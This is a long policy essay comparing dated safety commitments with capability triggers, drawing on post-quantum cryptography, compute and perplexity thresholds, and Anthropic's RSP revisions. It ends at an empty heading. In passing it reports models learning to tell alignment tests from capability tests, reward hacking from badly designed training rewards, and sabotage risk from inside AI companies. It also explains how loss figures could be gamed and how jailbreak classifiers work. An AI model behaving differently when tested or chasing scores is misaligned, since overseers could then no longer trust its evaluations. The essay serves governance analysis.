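Much of the encryption that protects internet traffic depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time, but that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could. The White House budget director told US agencies in a June 2026 memorandum, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), that no such machine was yet known to exist but that one might arrive in the coming decade. New encryption algorithms that should resist such a machine are already available.

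It would be risky to make the trigger for switching to post-quantum algorithms the arrival of a quantum computer that can break current encryption. According to *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), a draft plan from the US standards body NIST, getting from a new cryptographic standard to its full use has historically taken 10 to 20 years. Companies must build the algorithm into products, and other organisations must buy and install them. An adversary can also record encrypted messages now and read them once it has the computer, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The first government to build one would have good reason to hide it, so the trigger might fire without the potential victims knowing.

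Moody and colleagues express the problem using a rule named after Michele Mosca, the cryptographer who wrote *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015). Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the number of years needed to switch, and z the number of years until the machine exists. Some data will be exposed if:

x + y > z

Suppose that in 2026 a hospital holds records that must stay secret for 10 years. It needs 10 years to switch, and the machine will arrive in 15, in 2041. Here x + y is 20, more than 15. If the hospital starts at once, it finishes in 2036. A record encrypted the old way just before then must stay secret until 2046, but an adversary who copied it can read it from 2041. Records from the last five years before the switch are exposed, and the hospital would have had to start in 2021 to avoid this. If it waits for the trigger, it starts in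 2041 and finishes in 2051, exposing 20 years of records.

Mosca's rule adds x, the period for which an early theft still does harm, to y, the lead time from the AI calculation. AI companies face a similar problem, because better security next year will not recover algorithms or model weights that thieves copy today. Westover's point about theft is strongest here, because even a perfectly timed trigger on deployment would come too late.

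The calculation is different for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software. A signature usually has to be secure only when somebody checks it, so x is close to zero. Moody and colleagues say that organisations can keep using the old algorithms to verify identity until the machine exists and must then turn them off. This trigger is workable if the replacements are already in place and somebody notices that the machine exists. Some devices need the replacements earlier because their method of checking signatures is fixed at manufacture.

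#### The deadlines and how they moved

The 2035 date comes from a 2022 national security memorandum, which set the goal of removing as much of the quantum risk as was feasible by that year. NIST's 2024 draft added an intermediate date of 2030. According to *NIST's Roadmap*, a web page that reproduces part of the draft's timetable, NIST would "deprecate" the weaker versions of common algorithms such as RSA after 2030, which means organisations could still use them but would have to judge the risk for themselves. After 2035 NIST would disallow them, along with the stronger versions, which a quantum computer could also break.

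The 2030 date was less strict than it looked because NIST had made the duty attached to it much lighter. NIST had previously expected to ban the weaker versions outright from 1 January 2031, but changed this to deprecation at almost the same date because organisations would be moving to quantum-resistant algorithms around then.

The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 22 June, tightened the timetable for the US government's most important systems. Agencies have until 31 December 2030 to move them to quantum-resistant methods of agreeing on encryption keys. They have another year for digital signatures, which fits the lower urgency that Mosca's rule implies. The order also calls for a proposed rule that would make certain government contractors comply by the end of 2030. National security systems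 follow a separate process.

Vought repeated the 2022 goal of removing as much quantum risk as feasible but moved the date from 2035 to 2030. Agencies had 120 days to submit plans, and they must run pilots in 2027 and 2028 before moving their priority systems. They have until 2035 to move the remaining systems, depending on risk and which products are available.

Even the new date, which makes agencies start before the trigger fires, may be too late for some data. If the machine arrives at the end of 2036, within the decade Vought mentions, anything an agency encrypts the old way just before the 2030 deadline would stay secret for only six years. That may be long enough for a routine contract, but not for a medical record or the name of an informant.

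### What a wrong forecast costs

Defenders of triggers can point to how quickly forecasts of AI progress change. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the AI Futures Project who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50 per cent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. A superhuman AI researcher is roughly one good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI. By 10 November, as Lifland and colleagues explain, every member of the forecasting team thought it would probably arrive in 2027. If a government had used the August forecast to require safeguards by the end of 2028, its deadline would have been at least a year too late according to the November forecast. If Naam is right about real-world progress, the November forecast is too early, and companies that slow down in January 2027 will give up useful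 progress for little benefit.

IFP, a US think tank on innovation policy, proposes a conditional version of the slowdown. Policymakers would first work out which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. They would encourage a company to move resources away from that research, for example towards new applications of AI, only if it exceeded a threshold. This is much like Larsen and Dean's proposal to move compute from research to customers, but it would begin only after evidence of danger. IFP would wait because it thinks a needless slowdown could delay economic growth and new cures for diseases.

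In principle, an early enough trigger can do anything a date can. If growth were steady and everyone knew its rate, a threshold at 1/23 of c* and a date 18 months before the danger would start the work on the same day. In practice, a trigger corrects for a bad forecast only until it fires, and for the next 18 months it is as exposed to surprises as a date is. A trigger is therefore most valuable when the danger is many years away and safeguards take only a few months to build.

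But a trigger provides warning only if current models haven't reached it yet. In the 160-hour example with a four-month doubling time, models would have passed the seven-hour trigger less than two months after Claude Opus 4.5. A company that accepted those numbers in December 2026 should already be building safeguards, so the trigger would have the same effect as a commitment to start today. Westover similarly argues, without the formula, that recent security failures, including a break-in at Anthropic by researchers from a security start-up, are already enough evidence that development at full speed is unsafe. The January start is therefore more a claim that a sensible trigger has already fired than a rejection of triggers.

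The choice then depends on which mistake would be worse. Agencies switching to new encryption can start early at fairly low cost. Vought tells them to combine the work with planned software upgrades and hardware replacements, and they can keep operating throughout. Better security at AI companies might be similar, since stolen weights and algorithms are a problem no matter when the dangerous model arrives. A fixed date suits safeguards like these because they take years and are worth having even if the forecast is wrong.

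A cap on AI research does much more harm if it comes too early. Westover puts the US lead over China at several months, while Larsen and Dean's cap would delay American progress by about a year. Westover thinks the lead is larger than it looks because Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances, so a US slowdown would also slow them down. If that is right, the cap gives everyone more time. If Chinese developers can keep advancing on their own, the US could lose its lead before it has the international agreement that the extra year was meant to make possible.

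## Can the measurement behind a trigger be gamed or outgrown?

Anyone can check whether a date has passed, but a developer usually tests its own models and judges the results. This gives it a reason to hope for low scores and to interpret ambiguous ones in its own favor, even if nobody intends to cheat.

### Promises when only one side knows the facts

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), by Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos, works out what sort of promise suits this situation. It studies someone who wants to save but knows that spending will be tempting later. This person will also learn facts that nobody else can check, such as how urgent a purchase is. A strict rule stops bad spending but also blocks some good spending, so the paper analyzes which choices the person should rule out in advance.

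An invented AI company faces much the same problem. Each year it divides its budget between making its models more capable and making them safer. Let s be the share for safety, and let θ be how valuable capability work turns out to be that year, which only the company sees. When it plans ahead, the company wants to maximise

θ ln(1 − s) + ln s

When the year arrives, competition tempts it to give safety only a fraction β of that weight, so it maximises

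θ ln(1 − s) + β ln s

The best share is 1/(1 + θ) by the first formula and β/(β + θ) by the second, so the company always spends less on safety than it had planned. In the table, β is 0.8 and θ is assumed to be equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 3.

| θ | Share planned in advance | Share chosen under temptation | Share with a 29% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 33% | 29% | 29% |
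| 2.5 | 29% | 24% | 29% |
| 3 | 25% | 21% | 29% |

The best floor here is 29 per cent (exactly 2/7). It binds whenever θ is above 2, and it is the ideal share when θ is 2.5, the average for those years. It is too high when θ is 3, but an exemption letting the company go down to 25 per cent in such a year would not help. The company also prefers 25 per cent to 29 when θ is 2.5, so it would claim the exemption then too, and nobody could prove it wrong. Amador, Werning and Angeletos prove that a floor is always part of the best rule. If the probabilities meet a certain condition, as they do here, the floor alone is the best rule, and no exemption based on the company's own report improves on it.

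Frontier AI fits several of the economists' assumptions. Developers know more than outsiders and are predictably tempted to go ahead. The economists also apply their model to cases where one person's choices harm others, and an AI company would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

Other assumptions of the model fit AI pledges badly. In the model, nobody can change the floor once it is set, but a company's board can amend a voluntary policy. Choosing the right floor also requires knowing how strong the temptation will be and how likely each value of θ is, which nobody knows for AI. Finally, savings are easy to observe, but compliance with Larsen and Dean's 15 per cent cap on capabilities research is hard to check.

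The result supports a constant limit like that cap more directly than it supports a date. A dated promise shares the floor's main advantage, since nothing in it depends on the company's report. But the date sets only when the duty starts, not how demanding it is.

The model also assumes that the company knows the truth and that nobody else can find it out. Outsiders can check some test results, which makes triggers more workable than the model implies. But a developer may not know what its own AI system can do.

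### How a test can miss a crossing

The elicitation techniques missing from some of Anthropic's tests, as the company admitted in October 2024, included best-of-N sampling, in which the model makes N attempts and the testers keep the best. Suppose a model succeeds at a task on 10 per cent of its attempts. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent

If the threshold is a 50 per cent success rate, the model scores far below it with one attempt and well above it with ten. The right score depends on whether a real attacker could try ten times and recognise the attempt that worked. That is easy with software that either runs or crashes, and much harder with a pathogen.

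More seriously, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold safety margin in its first RSP, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. It relied instead on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly. But its calculation, which left a third of the distance to the danger point as slack, depended on a quantity it could not measure.

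Anthropic had also replaced the placeholder tasks that its policy specified for testing whether models could act autonomously. It thought the new tasks were better, and the policy was ambiguous about whether such a change required an amendment first. Anthropic may well have been right about the tasks, but outsiders who can't run both sets can't tell whether the new ones are better or just easier.

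*Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) found that recent models are also increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model behaves the same in a test as in ordinary use.

Even a developer that tests well will get uncertain results, and it must decide whether to wait until a test proves the capability present or act as soon as it can no longer rule the capability out. Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 8 hours, and each measurement could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Proving that a model has crossed the threshold requires a measured horizon of at least 16 hours, while ruling out a crossing requires one below 4 hours. If horizons double every four months, the duty starts eight months earlier under the ruling-out standard, even with the same models and tests.

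The ruling-out standard in Anthropic's 2025 RSP becomes harder to apply as models approach the threshold. In February 2026, the company was struggling to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to describe the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic determined that the model had not crossed it, relying partly on the subjective assessments that it regretted having to use. A company's subjective assessment is close to the kind of report that Amador, Werning and Angeletos assume, which nobody else can verify.

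Anthropic responded by adding a trigger that was easier to judge. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Comparing a model with its predecessor is easier than comparing it with an imagined junior colleague, because testers can give both models the same tasks. Anthropic still decides what "clearly" means, but it has less room to dispute whether a model has met the trigger.

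METR has had the same difficulty as Anthropic. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's tests of public models and concluded that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Computing power as a stand-in for capability

Lawmakers have avoided some of these problems by basing triggers on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The count doesn't depend on a tester's skill, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

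Both laws count more than the first training run. The EU includes computing used to improve a model before release, such as generating synthetic data and fine-tuning (further training on narrower material). California adds any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer to the original run. If a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run and 5 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the model exceeds California's threshold, though neither stage does alone. But neither law lists the experiments a company runs to find better methods, or the computing a model uses to answer questions after release.

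Those omissions matter more as methods improve. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on frontier AI relied largely on the assumption that capability comes from ever larger pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were already turning to models that become more capable by reasoning longer before they answer.

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer provided much stronger evidence that training compute was no longer a good proxy for capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations. Better algorithms had contributed more to recent capability gains than larger training runs. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026),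 a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run, even if it put no limit on the pace of its research. If so, a trigger at that level might never fire.

Kaplan's disclosure does not show that Anthropic is exempt from the laws, because it covers only most of the company's models and he may count computing power differently than California does. But outsiders had generally overestimated the computing power behind Claude, so even this simple measure depended on information that only the company had.

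A fixed compute threshold loses its grip at a rate that is easy to calculate. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would need only 10²⁶/3³, or about 4 × 10²⁴, by 2026. Since June 2026 Anthropic has called for a lower threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. At this invented rate, a tenfold cut makes up for

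ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

of progress in algorithms. If the computing needed fell to a sixth each year, it would make up for less than sixteen months. The lower line would also catch more models that used a lot of computing power badly and pose little danger. The EU has a way round the problem, because the European Commission can designate a model below the line if it is as capable as those above it. But somebody must then judge capability after all.

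### Perplexity as a shared trigger

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity reflects better algorithms as well as bigger computers.

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If p₁, p₂, … pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that actually came next, its log-perplexity, also known as loss, is

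L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and its perplexity is e^L. Suppose a passage has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The average of the three logarithms, with the sign reversed, is 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average the model was as unsure as somebody choosing between four equally likely options. A model that predicts better has a lower perplexity.

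The measure has several attractions as a trigger. It sums up a wide range of abilities in one number, and it doesn't reach a maximum as exam-like benchmarks do. Developers can measure it after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for doing tasks well. It needs no elicitation, since testers only look up the probabilities the model assigns. It may also give warning of abilities that nobody has written a test for. Pachocki believes that surprising new capabilities mainly come from better prediction. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.7, though he does not know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

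Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki names neither a level for the first limit nor a starting date.

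Judging by OpenAI's figures, a limit at 0.7 would probably bind soon. Its log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and an unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the recent rate, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.7 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the old rate, it would have taken a year and a half to reach 0.7.

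#### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to making it the basis for a limit. His main evidence compares pretraining loss with an in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. These are the figures that 机器之心 reports:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
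| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models improved enormously.

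The much lower Claude figures don't show that Claude predicts text better than OpenAI's models, because the companies may have used different test passages and their models divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers the average loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 1 and 0.77. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead makes the figures comparable, provided everyone uses the same passages.

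OpenAI's test used passages from its own codebase, which other companies do not have, and OpenAI admits that the sample was small. Some critics suspect that its scores improved partly because newer models train on more code. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that results for 19 models with downloadable weights depended little on whether the test used code, web pages or other text.

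Ivanov also estimated how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. Models with the same perplexity gained 6.9 points a year on the Epoch index, against 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, with a plausible range from about a third to three quarters of the usual speed. That would still be valuable, because developers would have about twice as long to prepare for any given level of ability. But companies under a cap would put more effort into everything except pretraining, so the real slowdown could well be smaller.

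#### Gaming the loss

A company could also make its loss look worse on purpose. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, and since −ln 0 is infinite, so is its perplexity, however capable it is otherwise. An auditor would spot such a crude trick, but Kaplan thinks companies could raise the loss more subtly by changing training details, without weakening the finished model.

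They would give up almost nothing by doing this, because customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss. A company that wanted a lower score on the Epoch index would have to make its product worse or lie about the results. Kaplan has identified a useful general test for a trigger, which is whether a company can change the measurement without giving up anything it values. If it can, the measurement won't stay reliable once money depends on it.

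Kaplan also argues that a cap on loss would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of training tasks for reinforcement learning, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. He compares four recent Claude models that went through the later stages of training together. In an automated audit, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour, the smallest model scored 3.19 and the largest 2.67. Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. His company also competes with OpenAI and would have to observe the limit.

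On the other side, OpenAI has found that models with a lower loss can do more tasks without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects that companies can use stronger models as better monitors. Neither company has shown which danger is greater. There is much better evidence that models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability, which is enough to rule out loss as the only trigger.

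Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of finished models and of how much AI speeds up AI research. A limit could then apply as soon as any of these measures crossed its threshold. The combination is harder to game or outgrow because the measures fail in different ways. Poor elicitation can lower a benchmark score and reinforcement learning can raise it, but neither changes the pretraining loss. Using several measures also produces more false alarms. If each of three independent measures has a 5 per cent chance of giving a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 14 per cent.

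### What outside evaluators can and cannot fix

An outside evaluator who can test the models undermines the assumption that nobody can check the company's report. Whether this makes the company honest depends on the odds and the penalty. If hiding a crossing is worth G to the company, evaluators detect the concealment with probability q and the penalty is P, honesty pays only if

q × P > G

Suppose a delayed release would cost a company $1 billion and evaluators would catch half of all false reports. The penalty for a false report must then exceed $2 billion to deter the company from filing one. Voluntary pledges rarely carry any fine, so the penalty is mostly damage to the company's reputation.

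The chance of detection depends heavily on access. In November 2026 Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, while Fable 5.2, its best released model, scored 179.4. An evaluator limited to released models would have missed that difference, although the internal model is the one most likely to speed up AI research. Evaluators also need enough time and suitable tools, since users may spend months finding abilities that a short test missed. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has announced a pilot with OpenAI to work towards this.

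This kind of access usually comes with confidentiality. METR published a graph of the capabilities of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, but could share almost none of the underlying data, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026). The forum user redrew the graph with other trend lines and found that a large jump with one model, followed by a moderate acceleration, also fitted well. This informal exercise shows that readers had to take much of METR's interpretation on trust, though not that METR was wrong. The evaluator therefore had some of the private knowledge that only the company had before.

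Evaluators also need independence from the company that gives them access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers the company chooses. This makes it harder for managers to pick a friendly reviewer, although the trust is part of Anthropic's governance.

Independent evaluators have no motive to underestimate a model, but they can still struggle to measure it. METR, for example, finds capabilities for AI research increasingly hard to assess. Outsiders can measure simple quantities more reliably. They could count training operations from a company's logs, or measure loss on passages the company has never seen. Those checks would stop a company from misreporting its figures, but it could still train a highly capable model that stays within the permitted limits.

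## What did companies do to their triggers as models came close?

A developer that dislikes a trigger can rewrite the threshold instead of gaming the test. Anthropic's record is the easiest to follow because the company logs its revisions. It published nine versions of its RSP between September 2023 and July 2026, and several of the changes affected a threshold its next models were likely to reach or a safeguard they were likely to need.

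### The changes before ASL-3

Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised ASL-3 protections not only for models that could help with weapons but also for any model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. It defined those signs as a 50 per cent success rate on a list of tasks. In October 2024 the company turned this second trigger into a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would face more tests, and Anthropic would speed up its work on stronger safeguards, but ASL-3 would no longer follow automatically. Anthropic explained in its changelog that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and that it now thought these abilities, at the level it had first chosen, did not call for ASL-3.

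The new checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Models were not close to it, since METR's measurements put the time horizon of Anthropic's best model at well under an hour. In the same revision, Anthropic made the policy stricter by adding a threshold for AI research and requiring its staff to show that a model was safely below each threshold. But it also replaced the sixfold safety margin and other fixed testing rules with general requirements. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical comparison of the two texts, also notes that the 2024 policy dealt only with security, whereas the 2023 policy dealt with "containment", which covers a model escaping as well as somebody stealing it. The critic concedes that this made little difference at ASL-3.

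Models were much closer to the triggers when Anthropic made its next change. In 2023 it had promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training its first ASL-3 model, so that it would always know the next warning sign. It dropped this promise on 31 March 2025, reasoning that capability thresholds do not fall into neat levels, so tying tests to levels added needless complexity. Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. When it launched Claude Sonnet 3.7, before dropping the promise, Anthropic had acknowledged that models in the near future might need ASL-3 protections. It released a model with those protections less than eight weeks after dropping the promise.

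The reasoning has some merit, because a model can be strong in biology and weak at AI research. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic could not have published the next set of tests for each subject separately. The 2025 policy named some higher thresholds, such as substantially helping a state's weapons programme, but did not specify the tests that would show a model was approaching them.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The earlier text required it to prevent anyone except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from stealing a model's weights. The new text excluded all state-compromised insiders, along with any employee who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely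 to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. With automated AI research, it was worried about models sabotaging its work from inside, which does not require theft.

Critics replied that a criminal group might steal a valuable model for other reasons and that the model could then spread widely. Outside attackers often get in by taking over an employee's account, so a standard that excludes insiders may also offer less protection against outsiders. Anthropic did not say how many employees the exclusion covered, so it could have been a handful or much of the technical staff.

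Karnofsky later wrote that people had interpreted the ASL-3 security standard differently. Some thought it required preventing even technical employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks the company probably met even without its most unusual new control. The May edit resolved the ambiguity in favour of the lower standard, which Anthropic could meet.

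### What the ASL-3 trigger made Anthropic build

Anthropic announced the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, 2025). It had not determined that the model needed them. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that Opus 4 had done better than earlier models at advising novices on biological weapons (Lovely, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, 2025). Anthropic had begun preparing before it had these results because, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it expected that one of its next few models might cross the threshold.

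Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes the classifiers the company built. These are separate AI models that read what users ask and what Claude answers, and block a narrow class of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably extract a long series of dangerous answers. They aren't designed to stop someone from learning a single fact, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks and uses the results to train new classifiers.

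Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. The least common control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights take up 2,000 gigabytes, a thief could copy them in 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second. At five gigabytes per hour, the theft would take nearly 17 days, giving the security team that long to notice. Anthropic described its first limits as preliminary and expected to lower them over time.

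This is the best evidence that a trigger can force a company to do real work. Karnofsky says researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the RSP. Other staff then had to fit the classifiers into the company's products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and make sure that partners selling Claude on other platforms used them too. Karnofsky has a stake in this account, but outsiders can test the classifiers by attacking them, so the evidence does not rest entirely on his word.

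The protections may not slow a determined attacker much. A commenter on Karnofsky's post estimated that jailbreaking almost any model would take about ten hours, a small fraction of the time needed to build a biological weapon. The estimate is weak, since the commenter had spent only about five hours thinking about the question. Karnofsky worries that the focus on model weights led Anthropic to neglect many small, dull security improvements that would have helped against a wider range of threats.

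The next trigger did not have the same effect. Anthropic had barely defined ASL-4, but people generally took it to require protection against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. Staff could either try long shots that would probably waste resources or improve security bit by bit and hope that the threshold was far away. He concluded that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. If he is right, triggers are least able to force work on the hardest safeguards, which the most dangerous models need.

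### Version 3 and the end of the general duty to pause

Anthropic gave up its general duty to pause when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not make a strong case that they were either safe or dangerous. A large laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models come out before they finish. Meanwhile, US politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

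The safeguards needed for later models were a further problem. RAND, a US think tank, ranks the security of model weights on a scale whose top level, 5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND considers level 5 currently impossible and expects that reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

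Anthropic also argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that the company would, within two years, cross thresholds that would probably require ASL-4. The company was much closer to another threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February it reported difficulty ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had this ability, and two weeks later it removed the threshold. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, note that Anthropic kept only the higher threshold for AI research. It therefore no longer promises the written case about misaligned goals that the lower threshold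 required, though its new Risk Reports may include some of the same material.

Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. This is how the two compare in the July 2026 text:

| When models can... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams have not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
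| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections of that strength to more uses and advise policymakers on specific threats | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security at about RAND's level 4 |
| Sabotage important work, for example inside an AI company | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
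| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test alignment and publish externally reviewed reports | Make strong arguments covering attacks by states, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and the models themselves |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage, but does not guarantee that it will. For automated AI research, it says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced". In the industry column it now asks for arguments instead of fixed lists of controls, because it found the lists too rigid for safeguards that nobody has yet built. This change lets developers look for better methods, but it could also let them accept a weak argument.

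Version 3 is stricter about disclosure. The Risk Reports must cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use, and the company must state whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it goes ahead largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report, and Anthropic must explain what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Williams and Freund add that Version 3 did not lower any safeguard already in place.

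### Promises that depend on competitors

In Appendix A of the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations. The promise covers only models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research or, where Anthropic is ahead, are about to cross it.

In one case, Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors and must delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. Delaying uses up that lead. If Anthropic is four months ahead of a rival that keeps working, the duty ends after about four months, even if Anthropic still can't show that the risk is contained.

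In the other, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does. A single careless rival is enough to cancel this duty. Suppose there are five competitors and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of being careful enough. The chance that all five are is

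0.8⁵ ≈ 33 per cent

and Anthropic would still need strong evidence about each of them.

Neither promise covers a close race in which some rivals are careless, which was Anthropic's stated reason for rewriting the policy. Anthropic also makes a third promise, to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that it can adopt at similar cost, but this does not necessarily involve a delay. Karnofsky describes the appendix as a signal of intentions and thinks its benefits and drawbacks are both fairly small. He did not want Anthropic to commit to a costly pause that depended on facts about rivals it would struggle to learn. Anthropic remains free to pause for other reasons, and in November 2026 it postponed a training run.

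Anthropic's earlier policies also took competitors into account. In 2023 it allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and wrote that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. In October 2024 it replaced the emergency exception with a broader escape clause, which was still in the 2025 policy. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals fell short. It now starts with weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

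### Redefining automated AI research

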